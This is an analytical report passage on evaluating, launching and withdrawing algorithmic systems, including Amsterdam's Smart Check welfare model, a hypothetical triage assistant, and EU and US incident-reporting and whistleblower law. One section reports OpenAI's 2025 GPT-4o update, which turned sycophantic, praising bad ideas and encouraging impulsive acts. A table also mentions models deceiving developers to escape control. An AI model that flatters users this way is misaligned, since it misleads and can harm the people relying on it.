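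If a deployer does not withdraw a harmful system, a court may halt it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studies abandoned systems, including SyRI, a Dutch tool for detecting welfare fraud. A court halted the use of SyRI on human rights grounds.

### Comparing the system with what it replaces

The decision to launch a system should rest on how much harm each group would suffer with it and without it. Freedom from bias is the wrong test, because the existing process probably isn't free of bias either.

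The hospital did not log its nurses' decisions before it introduced the assistant, but it can still get a baseline. It could run the assistant in "shadow mode" in a few clinics for a month, scoring every patient without showing the nurses the scores. The nurses would decide as they used to, and the team could count how many of the patients the assistant would have recommended for a same-day appointment got one anyway.

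Suppose the nurses alone give same-day appointments to 75% of those uninsured patients and 80% of the insured ones. Applied to the patients in the team's log, the comparison would look like this:

| Same-day appointments | Nurses alone | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uninsured patients | 750 | 610 | −140 |
| 3,000 insured patients | 2,400 | 2,640 | +240 |
| All 4,000 patients | 3,150 | 3,250 | +100 |

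A manager who saw only the bottom row would keep the assistant, even though uninsured patients get 140 fewer appointments with it than with the nurses alone. If the nurses alone had served only half of the uninsured patients, uninsured patients would have got 110 more appointments with the assistant, which would be a good reason to keep it despite the gap of 27 percentage points.

Evaluators should count hard-to-reverse harms separately. A patient with a mild rash loses little by waiting a day, but a patient having a heart attack may die. If the hospital combines both in a single score, many small conveniences can outweigh a death. It could instead set a limit that no benefit can offset, such as allowing no increase in the number of patients with chest pain who go home without seeing a clinician.

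Almost any system can look acceptable beside a bad existing process, so the evaluator should also compare it with the best realistic alternative. If the assistant costs as much each year as 2,000 extra appointments, the managers should see what those appointments would do for the same patients.

Few organisations have made such comparisons in public. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that little evidence still exists on how government AI systems behave inside the organisations that use them. Amsterdam is a partial exception because it tested both its model and the caseworkers the model was meant to replace.

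### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

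The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator.

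Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. These were poor training data, as the newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Applications were labelled by whether they had been "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that staff could interpret this differently, so the model could pick up their biases. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

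The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. The council's feedback led the city to drop age as an input and use fewer inputs overall, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project. It wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

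The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

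The team checked its caseworkers in the same way and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

### Why one model can look biased in both directions

Whether the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. The table converts Lighthouse Reports' published percentages into numbers per 1,000 applicants in each group. "Wrongly" means that, according to the city's records, the application did not warrant investigation.

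| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| – rightly | 209 | 353 |
| – wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 654 | 470 |
| – although worth investigating | 261 | 244 |
| – rightly | 393 | 226 |

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants in each group. On that measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 177 per 1,000 compared with 137 per 1,000 Dutch applicants. The gap is wider among applicants who should not have been investigated, of whom the model flagged 44% in the non-Dutch group (177 of 403) and 26% in the Dutch group (137 of 530).

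But an investigator reviewing a flagged application may want to know how far to trust the flag. For Dutch applicants, 137 of 346 flags were wrong (40%), compared with 177 of 530 (33%) for non-Dutch applicants. On this measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because its flags were more often wrong for them.

Both results are correct. They differ because 597 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were recorded as worth investigating, compared with 470 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. A new model could treat both groups identically, catching 60% of the people worth investigating and wrongly flagging 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would flag 282 rightly and 159 wrongly, so 36% of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 358 rightly and 121 wrongly, so 25% of its flags would be wrong.

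The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of a group recorded as worth investigating, *t* the share of those people whom the model catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Then

wrong flags ÷ right flags = (*f* ÷ *t*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If two groups have the same *f* and *t* but different values of *p*, the ratio must differ between them, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

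The city could still have equalised some measures. If it had flagged 400 people per 1,000 in each group, 150 of them wrongly, both groups would have had the same number of flags, the same number of wrong flags and the same share of flags that were correct. However, a person who should have been left alone would have had a 37% chance of being flagged in the non-Dutch group and a 28% chance in the Dutch group. Better engineering can reduce the total number of errors, but somebody still has to choose which inequality to accept.

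The recorded rates may also be wrong, because they come from past judgements by city staff. If staff had wrongly recorded a problem for 35 of the 353 non-Dutch applicants whom the model seemed to flag correctly, 40% of the flags in that group would have been wrong, and the apparent bias against Dutch applicants would disappear. Mistakes about Dutch applicants would push the result the other way. About half of the people in this data were recorded as worth investigating, far more than the 7% whom caseworkers usually flagged. The figures therefore show how the measures behave, but not how many people in Amsterdam would have faced an investigation.

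For a system that triggers intrusive checks, the chance that a blameless person gets flagged is probably the best main measure, because it measures the risk to that person. However, its accuracy depends heavily on whether the records correctly show who is blameless. Evaluators should publish all the measures, say which they would prioritize and explain why, so that others can challenge the choice.

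### The reweighting and the pilot

Amsterdam tried to repair the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases from applicants with a Western nationality counted more if they had been worth investigating and less if not. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, the team did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data.

The city's repair corrected only for nationality. The new model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports later found that the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants had widened. A city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights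 advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could seem fair to migrants overall but still be unfair to migrant women.

In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new model, and this time a flag could have consequences. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

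Sources differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human would review the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes a third arrangement, in which an enforcement employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and other staff could still refer applications that the model had passed. (The sources also disagree on the dates. The register has the pilot running from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.)

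These accounts are compatible if staff reviewed applications only after the model had labelled them. Human review would then have given applicants some protection, but the city would have had no independent human decisions to compare with the model's. A deployer that wants both the protection and the comparison should have caseworkers screen a random sample of applications without seeing the model's label.

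The model probably flagged extra applicants because more than half of the cases it was trained on were worth investigating, which made a cutoff of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the 22% difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. It would then have wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, a gap that could plausibly arise by chance. If the model wrongly flagged many more people, chance would be a weaker explanation for the same percentage difference.

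### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for the city, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and refine the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

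The first argument for stopping was that the city had promised the model would lead to fewer investigations, and it led to more. The flags were no more accurate than before, so more flags meant more people investigated without cause, in a process that can delay payments to people who have little money. Nobody could explain why the bias had changed direction, so nobody could promise that the next version would work as intended. The Participation Council saw the result as confirmation of what it had feared from the start. De Zwart went further and considered the model's purpose illegitimate, and Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues against governments' use of risk profiling in general.

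Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so.

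The direction of the bias strengthens Berkers's point. In the pilot, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women, as the caseworkers were, so going back to the caseworkers did not remove the kind of bias that had ended the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, the city could not tell whose bias was larger during those months.

The city was still right to take the model out of live use, mainly because it led to more investigations without being any more accurate. That reason would hold even if the model and the caseworkers had been equally biased. The bias alone was a poor reason to prefer the caseworkers. De Koning's team could also have spent its 12 months running the model in shadow mode, with no applicant being investigated because of a score.

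The city made its real mistake after the pilot, when it acted as if ending the pilot had solved the problem. It had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center. In early December 2026 there was still no sign that the city had published it. *Rapportage verkenning anonieme brief*, a July 2024 report by Çelik, Berndsen and Baggen, is easily mistaken for it but covers allegations of racism among the welfare department's own staff, not how they treat applicants.

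A draft letter to the council from about mid-2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a sensible next step, a planned trial in which staff would add random checks to the ones they make on suspicion. Records of past investigations cover only people whom someone suspected. A random sample would show how often each group makes errors and whose errors caseworkers overlook, and provide better labels for any future model. But staff would be checking people whom nobody suspects, so the city should begin with documents it already holds and avoid home visits. No results of such a trial seem to be public.

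Evidence of human bias can go unused elsewhere too. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Journalists reported the analysis only in October 2026, though UWV's board had had it since December.

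Money was also part of the decision. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Comparing only the model and the caseworkers would have missed two alternatives. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

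### Agreeing on the rules before the launch

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. No pilot of 1,600 applications could have shown that, and the caseworkers would not have met that standard either. Without a standard that a system could realistically meet, managers are likely to base their decision on how much criticism they expect.

The deployer should therefore write down its rules before the first real case. The hospital might agree to the following:

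- The assistant stays on if uninsured patients get at least as many of the same-day appointments they need as they did from the nurses alone.
- The team pauses it if more patients with chest pain go home without seeing a clinician.
- The hospital withdraws it if two attempts at repair fail within six months.
- Whatever happens to the assistant, a named manager must reduce the gap between insured and uninsured patients and report on it every quarter.

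The last rule prevents what happened in Amsterdam, where the city stopped discussing the human bias when it dropped the model. The rules should also state how many patients the team needs before it draws a conclusion, so that one lucky or unlucky week doesn't determine the decision.

The project's manager should not make the final decision alone, since few people judge their own work harshly. Patients or their representatives should help set the rules while changes are still easy to make. Amsterdam's city council members first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

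Deployers also need to keep exact copies of each model and dataset. When Amsterdam reran its analyses for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those it had published. Lighthouse Reports found the differences too small to change the conclusions. Deployers need to keep public records up to date as well. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still gives the city's view from before the pilot that the model is fairer and more effective than staff.

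### How OpenAI launched and withdrew a flattering model

Amsterdam had clear figures against its model. OpenAI's evidence was harder to weigh in April 2025, when the company was about to update GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

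OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas and, as OpenAI later acknowledged, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

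On 2 May, OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The update used approval as a proxy for users' interests, much as the US health-risk algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. The trial with users could not reveal the problem because it also measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its testers had worried about tone but had not identified sycophancy as the danger.

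OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, let some users try an early version and announce even small updates.

A vague worry from experienced testers justifies a short delay, because they can often turn it into a test. A company can't stop a launch every time a tester has a bad feeling, or it would never launch anything. OpenAI could have asked its testers for the ten conversations that bothered them most, written fifty similar prompts and compared the old model's answers with the new one's. That might have taken a few days, and the update was not urgent.

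The case also shows the value of being able to undo a launch. OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone in about a day because it ran the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so it should demand stronger evidence before release.

Withdrawing a system can hurt people even when it is easy to do. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a model they relied on or felt attached to, and within days the company restored access for paying customers. Before withdrawing a system, its operator should find out who depends on it and give them notice, unless the danger is too urgent for that.

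### What labs' launch rules cover

The largest labs have written frameworks that set out when they will hold back a model. The 2025 versions concentrated on capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's covered similar dangers and, from September, harmful manipulation.

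Under such rules, a finding about the setting in which a model is used can block a launch only if it bears on one of the listed dangers. If a test showed that customers routinely shared passwords that gave strangers access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the lab would have to take that into account. A gap in same-day appointments would not count, however well the hospital documented it. OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update cover more everyday harms, but they concern the model's behavior, not what a customer's staff do with its answers.

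Labs revise these frameworks often, so an evaluator should read the current version before relying on it. Outsiders have had little influence over how labs apply them. Williams and Scurrell write that when frontier models were released, suspended and released again in mid-2026, capability disclosures and trade policy shaped the outcome, and no independent evaluator could contest it. They also argue that developers design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible.

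Usage rules, which tell customers what they may do with a model, are more relevant to the hospital's problem. Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have forbidden customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, housing and employment without human review. This protects people from a bad model but doesn't help the uninsured patients, because they lose their appointments during human review.

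There are good reasons not to block the release of a general model over findings like the hospital's. The same model may help pharmacists, teachers and programmers in many countries, and withholding it from them would not give the hospital's clinics any more appointments. The hospital might also switch to a competitor's model and get the same result. Bias among staff is so common that a lab that refused to supply any institution where it occurs would have very few customers.

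A lab can restrict only the use that causes harm. Before it supplies a model for triage, it could require each hospital to log decisions by patient group, compare them with a baseline and share the totals. If only one hospital's figures are bad, the fault probably lies there, and the lab can require the hospital to fix it before supplying the model further. If the gap between patient groups widens at eight of ten hospitals after they adopt the model, the lab can no longer treat the problem as local. It should stop offering the model for triage until it understands the cause, even if the model's advice is as accurate as before.

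## What the law requires to be reported and who is protected for reporting it

A developer or deployer may have to report a harm to an authority before anyone has decided what to do with the system. The table lists the main AI laws that create such duties. Its entries for US state rules follow METR's July 2026 summary.

| Rules | Who must report, and to whom | What they must report | How fast | Does a fault outside the model count? |
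|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers, to a national authority; deployers, to the developer and then the authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law on fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Biased data can count, but staff conduct usually does not |
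| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Probably, if the model contributed |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; a model that deceives its developer to escape control | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Hardly ever |
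| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Hardly ever |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Much the same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Hardly ever |

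None of these rules requires an outside evaluator to report, but an evaluator's report can start a client's deadline. Under *Article 73* of the EU text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the time limit runs from when the developer or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A hospital could hardly claim to be unaware of an incident after its own test team had sent it a memo. The team's timetable gave managers two weeks to reply, which would use nearly all of the 15 days.

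### The EU rules for high-risk systems

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for welfare and emergency triage. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that includes any organisation that has a system built and uses it under its own name. Amsterdam would therefore have been both provider and deployer of Smart Check.

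A developer must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If a patient died after bad advice from the triage assistant, for example, the developer would have to tell the authority before retraining the model.

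The Act also requires developers to monitor their systems after launch. If a system does not meet the Act's requirements, the developer must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and warn deployers. Developers who test a system in real conditions before launch must likewise report serious incidents, and must fix the problem at once or suspend the trial.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers that identify a serious incident to immediately tell the developer and then the authorities. Separately, if deployers have reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell both and stop using it. This rules out milder options, such as keeping the system on with conditions.

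The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's reporting duties. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version of this guidance, which the Act required by August 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of these duties. The rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the duties of deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, that duty probably has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

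Older products may remain exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only after a significant change in its design, and new customers can keep buying the unchanged version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital that never upgrades an old triage product might remain outside the rules indefinitely.

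### When a fault outside the model counts in the EU

An AI system can indirectly cause a serious incident. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the incident or malfunction. The involvement of a gatekeeper, such as the doctor, therefore does not excuse the developer.

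But all of the draft's examples of indirect harm start with a wrong output, and the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. If the assistant correctly recommends a same-day appointment and a nurse refuses it, the developer can argue that nothing went wrong with its product. The argument weakens once the developer knows that nurses in many hospitals do the same, because their conduct is no longer unexpected.

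The draft covers faults in the data better. Its examples of reportable discrimination include a lending model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, and software that schedules the replacement of water pipes using a variable correlated with a neighbourhood's ethnicity. In both cases, a pattern in society shapes the model's decisions, much as unequal spending shaped those of the US health-risk algorithm.

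The draft would limit reports to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, so that authorities are not flooded with reports that need no action. The Act's definition contains no such threshold. A single hospital may never treat enough patients to reach it, even if the same product causes the same harm in fifty hospitals, and only the developer or a regulator could add up those cases.

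If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health is reported under the EU's medical device law. That law's definition of an incident includes errors that users make because of a product's ergonomic features. An error could therefore qualify if the screen led nurses to misread an urgent rating, but it would not if they read the rating correctly and ignored it.

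### The rules for the most capable models

The EU's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They generally cover developers that used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, who must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most of the large developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

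Reports under the Code must trace the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Signatories must also tell deployers and users how to report incidents to them. This could help a lab learn that hospitals were having trouble with a product built on its model, if someone at a hospital recognised the problem and knew which model was involved.

The US state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It centers on catastrophic risk, meaning the death or injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also occur in one of a few ways, such as through a biological weapon, a cyberattack the AI carries out by itself, or loss of control over the model. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

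Most results from an evaluator's tests, even alarming ones, would not be reportable in California. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen (2026) point out that deception by a model doesn't count as an incident when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible, because otherwise the labs that tested hardest would have the most incidents to report. Large developers still have to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part.

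Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring independent audits. From 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and must explain any material departures from the law's requirements and recommend corrections. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

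This will give outside evaluators a formal but limited role. METR describes the audit as procedural because the auditor checks whether the developer wrote and followed its safety framework and published the required reports, not whether its models are safe. An auditor who noticed that the developer's customers were treating patients unfairly would have no reason to include that in the audit.

### What the laws leave out

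The laws in the table mostly don't cover harms that come from an institution's own habits. Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that helps decide who receives welfare. Such a model would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, so large-scale discrimination by Smart Check could have been a serious incident. The tests also found that the caseworkers were biased, but no AI system caused that bias, so the Act would not have required the city to report it.

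In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that deployers can be a source of bias. They gave deployers limited permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital can therefore use such data to check whether its assistant disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the provision makes clear that it creates no obligation to do so.

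There is a reasonable case for leaving these harms to other laws. Legislators wrote the frontier laws for dangers that no existing regulator handled, whereas discrimination and poor medical care already have their own laws, courts and inspectors. A benefits office should not escape those rules, or face extra ones, because it tested software. But much of the older law depends on complaints, which fail for the same reason as appeals. Patients cannot see the pattern, and an evaluator who can see it has no duty to report it.

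The next table shows how the EU and Californian rules apply to different causes of harm in the invented hospital, assuming that the EU's high-risk rules are in force and cover the assistant.

| What the investigation finds | EU rules | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly rates a patient's chest pain as minor, and the patient dies | The developer reports within 10 days, or under medical device law if the assistant is a device | No report |
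| Biased records taught the assistant to rate an ethnic minority's symptoms as less urgent | The developer probably reports within 15 days if many patients are affected | No report |
| Nurses refuse uninsured patients the appointments that the assistant recommends | Probably no incident report, but the hospital may have to suspend the assistant | No report |
| The clinic runs out of appointments | No report | No report |
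| Thieves copy the general-purpose model on which the assistant runs | The model's developer reports within 5 days under the Code | A report within 15 days if the theft leads to death or injury |

The third row is the hardest to judge. In the earlier comparison, uninsured patients got 140 fewer same-day appointments when the hospital used the assistant than when the nurses worked alone. The duty to suspend a system can apply even without a malfunction, so a regulator could argue that using the assistant as instructed had put those patients at risk. The hospital could answer that its nurses created the risk. Until an authority or court decides such a case, the hospital should get legal advice and record its reasons.

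It also matters which patients are affected. EU equality law on health care covers race and sex but has no general ban on favouring insured patients, so the gap would be more likely to count as a breach of fundamental rights if, for example, most of the uninsured patients belonged to an ethnic minority.

### What companies disclose to investors

Reports to authorities under the AI Act do not automatically become public. US securities law gives outsiders another source, because companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these disclosures cover the harms that AI systems later cause.

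Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had ever disclosed that type of risk.

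In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false information or a driver-assistance crash, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The study also sorted incidents by the three layers of evaluation that Weidinger and colleagues use. It found no disclosure for 44% of incidents that arose from a system's capabilities, 58% of those that arose from human interaction and 60% of those at the systemic level. Companies that had supplied the system had warned of the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. If deployers are the least likely to warn of AI risks, an evaluator cannot rely on their filings to learn about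 problems in the system around the model.

Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But 96% of harms to society still went undisclosed after the start of 2024. To see what chance alone would produce, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance, companies would have warned beforehand of 29% of the harms to society, but they actually warned of 1%.

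A match in this study means only that a company had mentioned the right type of risk. A general sentence about biased AI would count as a warning of a particular case of discrimination, so the true coverage is probably lower than half. The databases rely on news reports, which cover large, English-speaking companies more than others. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and 6,771 of the original incidents involved no SEC-registered company. Most public hospitals and benefits offices would be in that last group.

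The language models could have misread some incidents, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100. More fundamentally, the researchers could see what companies disclosed but not how much the incidents cost them. A company that left out a harm may have hidden a financial risk, or may have judged correctly that the harm would cost it nothing.

Allmendinger and colleagues favour requiring companies to disclose their effects on other people as well as on investors, or having regulators fine them for harming other people, which would make those harms financial risks. Fines would work only where the conduct breaks a law. Wider disclosure could also cover lawful harms, but only those the company has measured. A hospital chain that never logged its nurses' decisions, for example, could not report the 61% figure.

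### Who is protected for speaking up

Whistleblower laws usually specify who may report, what they may report and to whom. An evaluator who takes a true and serious finding to the wrong recipient may have no protection. Protection is especially uncertain for evaluators because many do not work for the company whose conduct worries them.

| Law | Lab employee | Independent contractor | Employee of an outside evaluation firm |
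|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the firm is a contractor or supplier |
| California SB 53 | Mainly staff who assess or manage critical safety risks | No | No |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | No |

Since August 2026, the EU directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool. Authorities that receive a report under the directive must normally acknowledge it within seven days and respond in substance within three months. The directive does not protect people who report lawful harm, and a hospital has few obligations under the AI Act to breach before December 2027 because most high-risk duties have been postponed.

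SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. The catastrophe provision would not protect a tester who reported that a lab's model was worsening care for uninsured patients.

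An older Californian law is broader and protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal statute to a government agency or to someone inside the organisation who can correct it. The state's health code also forbids hospitals from retaliating against employees who complain about the quality of care. These laws would be far more useful to the hypothetical test team than the one written for AI.

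The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still a bill in July 2026, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the US. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but note that it would not cover a researcher at an evaluation organisation who sees a lab misreport test results, because the researcher doesn't work for the lab. They would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

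The US Supreme Court set a precedent for wider protection in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), when it held that a law against retaliation for reporting fraud at public companies also protects employees of those companies' contractors. A lab might respond to wider protection by giving outsiders less access, but it would be hard to justify protecting independent contractors but not employees of contracting firms.

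The bill covers violations of federal law and substantial, specific dangers to public safety, health or national security. It does not cover violations of state law, so someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. The bill covers dangers that break no law only if the company failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues want to remove this condition because a company could cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that the whistleblower was not protected.

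That condition would also cause trouble for anyone who followed the accountants' NOCLAR standard and went to managers first, because the longer the managers keep replying, the harder it may be to prove that they failed to respond.

### When raising risks is part of the job

Testers may also lack protection for "duty speech", the legal term for reports made as part of one's job. Whistleblower protection applies most clearly to employees who step outside their normal role to report wrongdoing, but an evaluator's normal role is to report what is wrong. If a lab dismissed a tester after a critical report, it could argue that the report was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, find that US states do not protect duty speech consistently, and recommend that new laws cover it explicitly.

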